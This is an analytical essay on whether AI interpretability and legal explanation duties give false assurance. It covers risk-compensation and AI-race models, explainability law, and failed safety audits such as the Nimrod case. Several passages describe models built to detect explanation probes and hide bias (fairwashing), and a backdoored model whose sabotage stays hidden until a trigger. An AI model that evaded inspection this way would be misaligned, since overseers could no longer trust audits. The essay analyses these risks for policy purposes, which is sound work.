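A simple model illustrates how much difference an error can make, though it doesn't estimate the effect for any real company. A developer chooses a scale x, which represents how powerful its AI is and how widely it is deployed. Each unit of scale brings a benefit b. Without a safety tool, the expected harm is kx²/2, where k measures how dangerous the technology is, so doubling the scale quadruples the expected harm.

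The developer believes that its tool removes a share s of the harm, while the true share is t. It therefore chooses x to maximise

bx − (1 − s)kx²/2

The best choice is the point where a little more scale would add as much expected harm as benefit, which gives

x = b/((1 − s)k)

The developer's choice depends only on s, but the actual harm also depends on t. In the table, scale is in units of b/k and the other quantities are in units of b²/k.

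| Believed reduction (s) | True reduction (t) | Scale | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A developer that wrongly believes its tool removes half the harm does much worse than one with no tool. The same scale would be a good choice if the tool really did remove half the harm, so the damage comes from the gap between the believed and actual reductions, not from expanding. If a tool removes 10% of the harm, a developer that believes it removes more than about 32% would be better off without it. If the developer believes it removes more than 55%, the expected harm would exceed the benefit.

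A developer loses little by underrating a weak tool. If it ignores the 10% reduction, its net benefit is 0.55 instead of 0.56. It would lose more by ignoring a tool that removes half the harm, since its net benefit would be 0.75 instead of 1. A developer unsure whether its tool is weak or strong can therefore lose by overrating or underrating it, but if the tool is weak, overrating it is by far the worse mistake.

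Now suppose that outsiders bear half of the harm and the developer ignores that half. Without a tool, the developer chooses a scale of 2, and outsiders suffer an expected harm of 1. With an accurate 10% tool, the developer chooses a scale of 2.22, and outsiders' expected harm rises to 1.11. The developer's net benefit rises from 1 to 1.11. Nobody has made a mistake, but the outsiders are worse off unless they share enough of the benefits. If a law had held the scale at 2, the same tool would have cut their expected harm to 0.9.

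This result depends on how strongly the developer responds. A tool that cuts harm by 10% at any given scale reduces total harm as long as the scale rises by less than about 5%, but in this model it rises by 11%. Real companies can't expand as freely as the developer in the model, for whom added harm is the only downside.

### What drivers do with safer cars

Road safety research gives some idea of how strongly people respond in practice. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules requiring safety equipment in cars. Engineering studies implied that the equipment prevented many deaths, but Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. He also argued that many buyers would have chosen safer cars without the rules, so riskier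 driving was not his only explanation for the result.

Later work on seat belts was more reassuring. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and road deaths across American states. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing belts made drivers more careless.

A study of Munich taxis suggests the opposite. The researchers compared cars that had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, with otherwise similar cars that did not. The cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers drove less carefully. Taxi drivers can feel that the brakes are better and earn more by driving faster, so they plausibly responded more strongly than usual.

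These results range from no clear offset to a complete one, so no single percentage fits every safety measure. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online tool for exploring AI competition, says that risk compensation usually reduces a safety measure's benefits without eliminating them, and gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples. The outcome is worse in the worked example, where even the accurate tool leads to more harm than no tool.

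An AI company is more like the taxi driver than the ordinary motorist in that it can profit directly from going faster. But a driver gets frequent feedback on the road, while a company may not learn that its deception probe is unreliable until after a serious failure.

### When companies are racing

Competition can increase this risk-taking. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them could increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more than skill.

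Modeling Cooperation's tool is based on a model that Robert Trager and four colleagues built to study what happens when safety research succeeds. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. In the model, companies can trade safety for performance, and the discovery lets them have more of both. Each company takes some of the gain as higher performance to beat its rivals. Competition can push them all to use up the whole safety gain, so that the systems deployed a few years later are as risky as before.

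The discovery does reduce risk if companies are already close to the limit of what they can build, because they can't easily turn extra safety into performance. Oddly, this means small safety advances may help most when companies care little about safety. Such companies have already pushed performance as far as they can, while more careful companies still have room to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety research might itself help companies raise that limit, but the model doesn't include this effect. An advance could even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely in practice.

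*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In the model, races were usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improved a state's chance of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a more hopeful result. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety advances at a fixed speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. If that firm exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

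Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, partly because firms can improve their AI at the speed of safety without any danger. If two equal firms do this forever, the value of each firm's future profits, relative to its current profit, is

1/(r − g(α − β))

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how much a firm gains from improving its own AI, and β is how much it loses when its rival improves. If r is 10% and α − β is 5%, raising g from 0.2 to 0.8 raises this value from 11.1 to 16.7. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh show that its overall effect favours restraint. Two firms that expect each other to race may still both do so, even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

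A tool that makes it less dangerous to exceed the safety level has the opposite effect, because lower risk makes racing more attractive. An interpretability advance could therefore encourage restraint by helping safety research keep up, or encourage speed by making a reckless lead seem survivable. In the model, both firms also know exactly where the safety level is. If an overrated tool made them overestimate that level, they could already be in danger while thinking they were being careful.

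Interpretability is especially prone to this problem because companies may use it both to make models safer and to judge when to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of AI that people can handle safely, and people use risk evaluation to tell when they are about to leave that range and must hold back. If the evaluation is mistaken, they could miss the point at which they should stop. The paper also argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI ability, which is a problem for Amodei's hope that interpretability can outpace AI.

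Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a model of three companies to try to separate the danger that comes from competition from the danger that comes from moral hazard. Each company counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk it creates, which is moral hazard, and also gains from finishing ahead of its rivals. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period takes 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

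If going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, competition explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, competition explains 44% and moral hazard explains the rest. These shares are averages over the order in which the causes are removed, because the order changes the result. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement.

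Gan's main analysis holds the companies' safety effort fixed, so it does not test whether a better tool makes them careless. But it suggests that safety work may achieve little if companies keep racing. Raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule reduces it to 4.1%.

People behave somewhat like this in a laboratory game too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The researchers concluded that both competition and the participants' attitudes to risk shaped these choices. A game can't show how an executive would act with a real company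 at stake, but it suggests that a safety tool could affect a leading company differently from one trying to catch up.

Safety research could also do harm without making anyone take more risk. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cautious companies may slow down in response to alarming findings while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. Subsidies could help cautious companies keep up, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that they often make the race safer when the subsidised company cares much more about safety than its rivals. If it cares only somewhat more, the subsidy can make the race more dangerous.

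### Segerie, Critch and the case for useful work

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argued that interpretability can create a "false sense of control" because researchers too easily feel they are getting guarantees when they have very little. He gave himself as an example. After spending five hours on the mathematics of small language models, he felt that he understood much more than he did. He also complained that people judge interpretability results too generously. Researchers had recently broken the safeguards of leading chatbots without explaining anything inside them, and he thought the AI safety community would have been far more excited if an interpretability team had done the same.

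In the terms of the worked example, Segerie claims that s is larger than t. He had good evidence that researchers can fool themselves, but he did not show that a company had taken a larger risk as a result. In a later review of his own post, he still leaned towards thinking he was right about the false sense of control, with 70–90% confidence.

Segerie also objected that interpretability reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then align it, when they could avoid building it. He called this perhaps his main objection. Richard Ngo replied that understanding what happens inside a network is how one makes it safe by design. He strongly opposed arguments that people should not do "useful work" because it might encourage others to do bad things. He wrote that such arguments can be correct in theory, but that in practice insisting on the perfect often gets in the way of the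 good.

Ngo's reply does not address the argument about false control, because he assumes that the work is useful, and an overrated tool may not be. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected more broadly that Segerie's reasons for doubting interpretability, such as its possible use in making AI more capable, applied to any technique for building aligned models. Shah wrote that if Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI development, he should have criticised alignment research in general.

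In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the researcher Andrew Critch argued more generally that no field of technical AI research is sure to help humanity, because its effect depends on who uses the results and how. Interpretability can help developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. Methods that make an AI do what people want also make it a better product, so companies adopt them almost at once. He concluded that safety advances almost always bring powerful AI sooner.

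Critch asked safety researchers to think about how companies and governments would use their work, but he did not tell them to stop. He thought faster progress could sometimes be safer. If powerful AI arrived much later, for example, it might be able to use a larger stock of computing power all at once.

Unlike Segerie's argument about false control, Critch's applies even to tools that work as well as people believe. In the worked example, a tool that makes the product more valuable raises b. If an accurate 10% tool also raises b by 10%, the expected harm rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the net benefit rises to 0.67 too. It is uncertain whether interpretability has had this effect. In his later review, Segerie wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted AI capabilities so far, and that he had probably been wrong to expect this kind of harm.

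Segerie's worry is justified when a company's confidence far exceeds its tool's accuracy and its decisions depend on that confidence. Current tools examine so little of a model that companies could easily become overconfident, although most published findings about released models have given them reasons to be less confident. Critch is right about tools that work but mainly help a company expand at other people's risk.

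Ngo has the better argument when something other than safety, such as a law or a chip shortage, limits what companies build, because a working safety tool can then reduce harm without leading to much expansion. His argument is also strong when a company would expand anyway, as Google did after its researchers lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. Abandoning interpretability would not prevent overconfidence, because executives could just as easily trust a model's good behaviour during tests too much.

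## Can legal duties to explain AI give false assurance?

Legal duties to explain an AI system's decisions can give false assurance, because a company can comply without helping people judge whether the system is fair or accurate. Most of these laws require reasons that a person can understand, and companies can often choose among several plausible ways of producing them. The evidence that companies could exploit this freedom is much stronger than the evidence that they do.

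### What do the laws require?

The main laws in Europe and the United States mostly require giving a person reasons for a decision, which is different from showing how the model works. A bank gives a reason when it tells an applicant that her debts were too high. To show how its model works, it would also have to explain how the model combines her debts with everything else in her application, and whether it treats other applicants the same way.

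The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Under Article 13, the company that develops such a system must make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, and who stay aware that people tend to rely on such output too much. The act does not specify what kind of explanation would prevent this over-reliance.

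In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues interpret a draft of Article 13 of the EU AI Act as requiring transparency about how a system functions, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer science sense. The main requirement's final wording is almost the same.

According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the article lets people affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, and relies on the developer's instructions for the information.

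The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026.

For now, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may have little effect. The amended act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit applies to Article 86 too, so a bank that keeps using an old credit model might never owe anyone an explanation under the act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

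The GDPR, the European data-protection law that has applied since 2018, requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Bordt and colleagues point out that a right "to obtain an explanation" of the decision is mentioned only in a recital, an introductory passage without the same binding force. Scholars argued for years about whether such a right existed. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter by ruling that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles an organisation actually applied to their data.

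In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, stated that this requirement applied equally to decisions made with complex algorithms. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Konrad and colleagues note that the duty remains because it comes from the law itself. The duty is modest, because under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

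### Do rules for the most powerful models ask for interpretability?

Recent rules for powerful AI models do not appear to require interpretability results. Companies can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for evaluations of their most powerful models and suggests methods such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things. A company could add interpretability results, but the choice of methods is largely its own. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe a method either. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. These rules are consistent with Amodei's advice that it was too early to mandate interpretability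 tests.

The California law forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that examined 30% of a model and announced that it had ruled out deception might therefore break the law, even though the law never required it to examine the model's internals.

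*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish what governments now want to know about AI models. It describes three pressures that favour such tests over evidence about mechanisms: the rush to release products, competition between countries, and the appeal of measures that are easy to collect. The paper presents this as a pattern and does not claim to have shown that the pressures caused it.

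The paper also distinguishes levels of access. To check an interpretability claim, an outside evaluator needs at least "grey-box" access, which includes a model's internal activity. Companies typically grant this under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure facility. If a law required interpretability evidence without giving outside evaluators this access, only the company could check its own findings.

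### How can a company comply without informing anyone?

Different methods can explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used post-hoc explanations. Twenty-one said they had often found that two methods disagreed about the same prediction. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

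The researchers then compared six popular methods. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. This measure is strict, because adding one word to the top of an otherwise identical list leaves no matching ranks. A looser measure, the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, can overstate agreement. One dataset, on criminal defendants, had only seven inputs, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their entries on average.

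Explanation methods sometimes agree. When the researchers divided photographs into regions, two common methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. (LIME approximates a model with a simple formula that works only for cases close to the one being explained.) But two other methods, which score single pixels, showed almost no correlation with each other (0.001).

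In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed people, most of whom had experience with these methods, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When SHAP was one of the options, they chose it about two-thirds of the time.

American credit rules allow explanations of the same decision to disagree. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select its reasons for denying credit. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

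| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Debts | 15 | 23 | 24 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 8 points short on debts and 5 on income, so debts are the main reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, she falls 12 points short on income and 9 on debts, so income is the main reason. Both answers are truthful, but she might act differently on each. A lender that gives several reasons may well mention both. If its model uses dozens of factors, though, the choice of method can determine which ones she hears about.

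Whoever makes this choice often has an interest in the result. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs in its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing an applicant who may accuse it of discrimination. The developer benefits from an accurate explanation, but the bank benefits from one that the applicant cannot challenge.

A bank can choose among explanations that give different reasons for the same decision. When researchers applied four explanation methods to one prediction about one person, SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 inputs, while DiCE gave the largest role to the ninth. A bank can also adjust a method's settings, change the group of people with whom it compares the applicant, or train a slightly different model that is just as accurate. The bank can do this without lying, because a complex model has no single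 correct ranking of reasons. An outsider can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes. They add that a society unwilling to leave companies any discretion would have to ban opaque models in these uses. As a milder remedy, regulators could specify the method, settings and comparison group in advance. This would stop a bank from trying several methods and sending the applicant whichever explanation suits the bank best, though the explanation from the specified method would still not be uniquely true.

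A dishonest company could also manipulate the explanations themselves. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by testing the model on many artificial variations of a real case. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that detected these variations and gave unbiased answers to them, while still discriminating in real cases. The resulting explanations could make a biased model look acceptable. Aïvodji and colleagues had demonstrated another technique that could do this, called fairwashing, in 2019. Neither experiment shows that a company has done this to its customers.

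A rule requiring two explanation methods to agree may fail to catch manipulation, because developers can train a model to increase agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses such training to spare users confusing conflicts between explanations, and a model trained this way may really be easier to explain. But once developers train for agreement, regulators can no longer treat it as independent evidence that an explanation is right.

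### What is the transparency fallacy?

Edwards and Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), before the GDPR took effect, that a right to explanation might create a "transparency fallacy". They compared it with online privacy notices. People click to accept terms they have not read and cannot negotiate, and the click makes collecting their data look legitimate. Similarly, offering explanations could make a system look accountable even though few of the people affected have the time, money or expertise to use them.

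The people most likely to ask for an explanation may also get the worst ones. Someone who thinks a system has misjudged her is more likely than average to be an unusual case. Many explanation methods simplify the model, as a trend line simplifies a scatter of points, so they describe unusual cases least well. Edwards and Veale acknowledge that nobody had tested whether this happens in practice.

An individual explanation can also miss harm to a group. Suppose a hiring system rejects a woman and the employer truthfully tells her that she had too few years of continuous experience. Somebody would have to compare many applicants to discover that the system rejects women more often than equally able men. Edwards and Veale therefore wanted regulators and campaign groups to be able to examine whole systems. Their later article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), still gave individual rights "a firm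 place in the toolbox", alongside impact assessments and judicial review.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools has the opposite weakness. It requires a recent bias audit, a public summary and a notice to candidates. Konrad and colleagues point out that the audit can reveal a disparity between groups without giving a rejected applicant any useful way to challenge the tool's part in the decision.

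Edwards and Veale's stronger fear, that individual rights will replace real oversight, has less support. European law combines explanations with oversight, at least on paper. The GDPR also requires impact assessments for risky uses of data, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly show duties that were slow or late. In the Court of Justice case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She had to go through a regulator and several courts to find out more. The judges held that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This kind of explanation is easier to understand, but it leaves the company some choice about which change to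 mention, since a higher income and a different address might each have changed the result.

Lawmakers postponed the EU's high-risk rules because they found that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance a heavier burden on companies than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the later deadline the most significant change for most businesses. A company is unlikely to have gained much false assurance from complying with Articles 13 and 14, since they do not yet apply. There seems to be no systematic study of whether the explanations people already receive under credit or data-protection law are accurate, or whether regulators scrutinize a company less after it provides them.

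### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues argue that evidence about a model's internals should inform a decision to deploy it but should not settle it. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the demand that companies fully understand their models before using them, which lawmakers might make because explanations are such uncertain evidence. A hospital could understand a model's mechanism and still have no plan for noticing when the model starts to fail. It could also safely use a model it does not understand, if staff can check every output.

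They first argue that AI performs unevenly on tasks that look alike. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should approve particular uses, not whole models. They also point out that societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain works. Patients instead depend on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

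They turn this into a six-part standard called Verification Coverage and rate how well existing rules provide each part in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice.

| Part | Question it answers | Areas rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? | None |
| Verifier strength | Can someone reliably check the outputs? | Criminal justice |
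| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | Medicine, credit, criminal justice |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | None |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Autonomous systems, criminal justice |
| Revocation readiness | Are there rules, set in advance, for withdrawing the system? | Employment, criminal justice |

Each of the six parts scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one missing part blocks authorisation. A full score only allows an institution to consider the deployment.

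To show why this matters, Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices (9.0%) approved by the FDA, the American regulator, contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale. Elsewhere they describe the figure as the share of devices with a surveillance plan, which could be a much weaker requirement than a study. The figure could also miss manufacturers that monitor a device without mentioning it in the documents.

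The minimum rule is very strict. If the lack of a documented study counted as a missing part, 630 of the 692 devices would lose authorisation, and patients would lose useful devices as well as bad ones. Even if a typical deployment had a 90% chance of providing each of the six parts, independently, only 53% of deployments would provide them all.

All five areas in the table have at least one low rating, so none would pass if "low" meant 0. Konrad and colleagues intend these ratings to diagnose the surrounding rules, and a careful hospital could do the monitoring that the rules don't require. But they also rate many parts "medium" without explaining whether that would count as 0 or 1, and a real deployment could pass or fail on that choice alone.

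Verification Coverage could itself become a paperwork exercise, because a company can name a responsible manager, publish an appeals procedure and write down the conditions for withdrawing a model, then ignore all three. Konrad and colleagues propose independent assessors who publish their disagreements. They also suggest measuring how appeals turn out and how quickly a company acts after a failure, which would be harder to fake than a document.

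The comparison with surgeons is weakest for the most powerful models, because monitoring and withdrawal work best when the first failures are visible and small. People have long experience of how surgeons fail, and one surgeon's mistake usually harms one patient. But millions of people may use copies of the same model, and every check could miss a hidden fault like the planted code-sabotage behavior until its trigger appeared.

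Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable, but none of their six parts specifically requires it. They also hold that autonomous, high-stakes use should not go ahead where nobody can verify the outputs. If behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden goal, and interpretability tools cannot yet do so either, this rule would seem to forbid much autonomous use of frontier models, though they do not draw that conclusion.

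It is also unclear how many lawmakers commit the open-box fallacy. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite the AI Act as a law that relies on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Their argument is more useful as a warning about future laws than as a criticism of current ones.

### The case for requiring explanations

A duty to explain can create demand for better tools. A lender that must give specific reasons has a motive to pay for more accurate methods, or to choose a model simple enough to display in full. But a law that accepts a particular kind of chart could have the opposite effect, because companies would have little reason to develop anything better.

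The clearest benefit is that reasons help people appeal. Suppose a lender tells an applicant it refused her because of a bankruptcy, but the bankruptcy belongs to someone with the same name. She only has to show that the record is wrong, and doesn't need to know how the model works or where SHAP would have ranked the bankruptcy. This fits the experiments on users' reliance, in which explanations seemed most useful when people could check them easily. Credit is also the only one of the five areas that Konrad and colleagues rate high for both accountability and contestability, and American lenders have had to give reasons for decades.

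Mandates can also expose companies that cannot or will not explain their decisions. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Without a legal duty to explain, the company could have refused to disclose it.

These benefits depend on whether someone can check what a company provides. An applicant can check the facts about herself, but she usually cannot check a ranking of factors or find a pattern of discrimination. Bordt and colleagues suggest that examiners would often do better to test a model's decisions directly. A regulator with access to a lender's model could submit thousands of test applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the results without relying on the lender's explanation.

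## What happened when partial inspection was taken for proof in other fields?

Like AI companies inspecting their models, factory auditors, aircraft engineers, credit analysts and doctors examine only part of what matters, and people have sometimes treated their approval as proof. Investigators studied three of the four cases below because they ended in disaster, so these cases show how false assurance can do harm but not how often it does. The fourth, medical screening, is more useful on that question because researchers have compared people who were invited for a test with people who were not.

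### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions.

Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors had passed the factory in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. The standard they used, SA8000, belongs to Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit that gets much of its money from corporations. It leaves inspections to licensed firms, in this case the Italian company RINA. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) explains that an SA8000 audit covers a company's policies, procedures and documentation. An auditor could confirm from documents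 that a factory has a fire plan without finding out whether its doors open.

*The human Price* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, had already found a locked fire exit on each of three visits, in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, while working for a European clothing company that was thinking of using the factory. When he confronted the owners, they replied that they were SA8000-certified and did not care whether he passed them, according to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*.

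RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when RINA audited it, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with Shaikh's visit at about the time of the audit. Both accounts could be true if managers unlocked the exit for RINA's inspectors and locked it again when they left, but then the audit was a poor test of how the factory normally operated. The audit report might settle the matter, but RINA says it cannot release it for legal reasons (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018).

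The factory's main customer was the German retailer KiK. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the certificate left neither KiK nor the owners with an incentive to make the factory safer. That is plausible, though it comes from a campaign group. The exit was already locked in 2010, so the August 2012 certificate did not create the hazard, but it could have discouraged a buyer from looking for it. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they ran a model business.

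In September 2020, a court in Karachi sentenced two men to death for starting the fire deliberately. A safety audit could hardly have predicted arson, but usable exits would have given more workers a chance to escape.

RINA says the body that accredits auditors significantly revised the standard after the fire, especially on fire safety. KiK paid compensation. In 2018, survivors and campaigners filed a complaint against RINA with Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinational companies (Italy National Contact Point, 2020). Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

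### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A year earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The government asked a senior lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

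BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The people who wrote the safety case did not adequately check what they wrote against the aircraft or how crews used it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several of the errors:

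- They claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire later started. The compartment had no such system.
- They wrote that a hot-air pipe in the compartment operated only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- They estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006.

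Aircrew could have corrected the error about the pipe, and maintenance staff could have corrected the one about leaks. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The most likely source of the fuel was a valve outside the compartment. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could run back along the aircraft, seep in through the joints and reach the hot pipe. The danger came from having the valve and the pipe so close together, and an engineer who checked them separately could have passed both because each worked as designed.

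Those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was evidence of safety, but weaker than it seemed, because the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated only from about 1989 and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s.

The safety case was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately did not disclose the scale of this gap when it handed over its work. The ministry's team could have discovered the gap by reading the company's reports carefully, but did not. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team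 later rated the hazard that probably caused the loss "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, but this does not mean the flawed one caused it. The RAF had flown Nimrods since 1969, long before regulations required a safety case in 2002, and would probably have kept flying them without one. The flawed safety case was harmful because it wasted the best opportunity to find the fault. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about the danger.

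*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. The government set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. Haddon-Cave had also wanted the armed forces to write shorter documents themselves and call them "risk cases", because people should manage risk instead of assuming safety. The authority's manual still calls them safety cases and reports that they were "all too often" just a store of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety. The reforms had therefore not fully fixed the problem.

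### Triple-A mortgage securities

Before 2008, American banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into slices, and the safest slices had first claim on the money. Credit rating agencies graded the slices and typically gave 80–95% of a bundle the top grade, triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, rated $4.7 trillion worth of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007.

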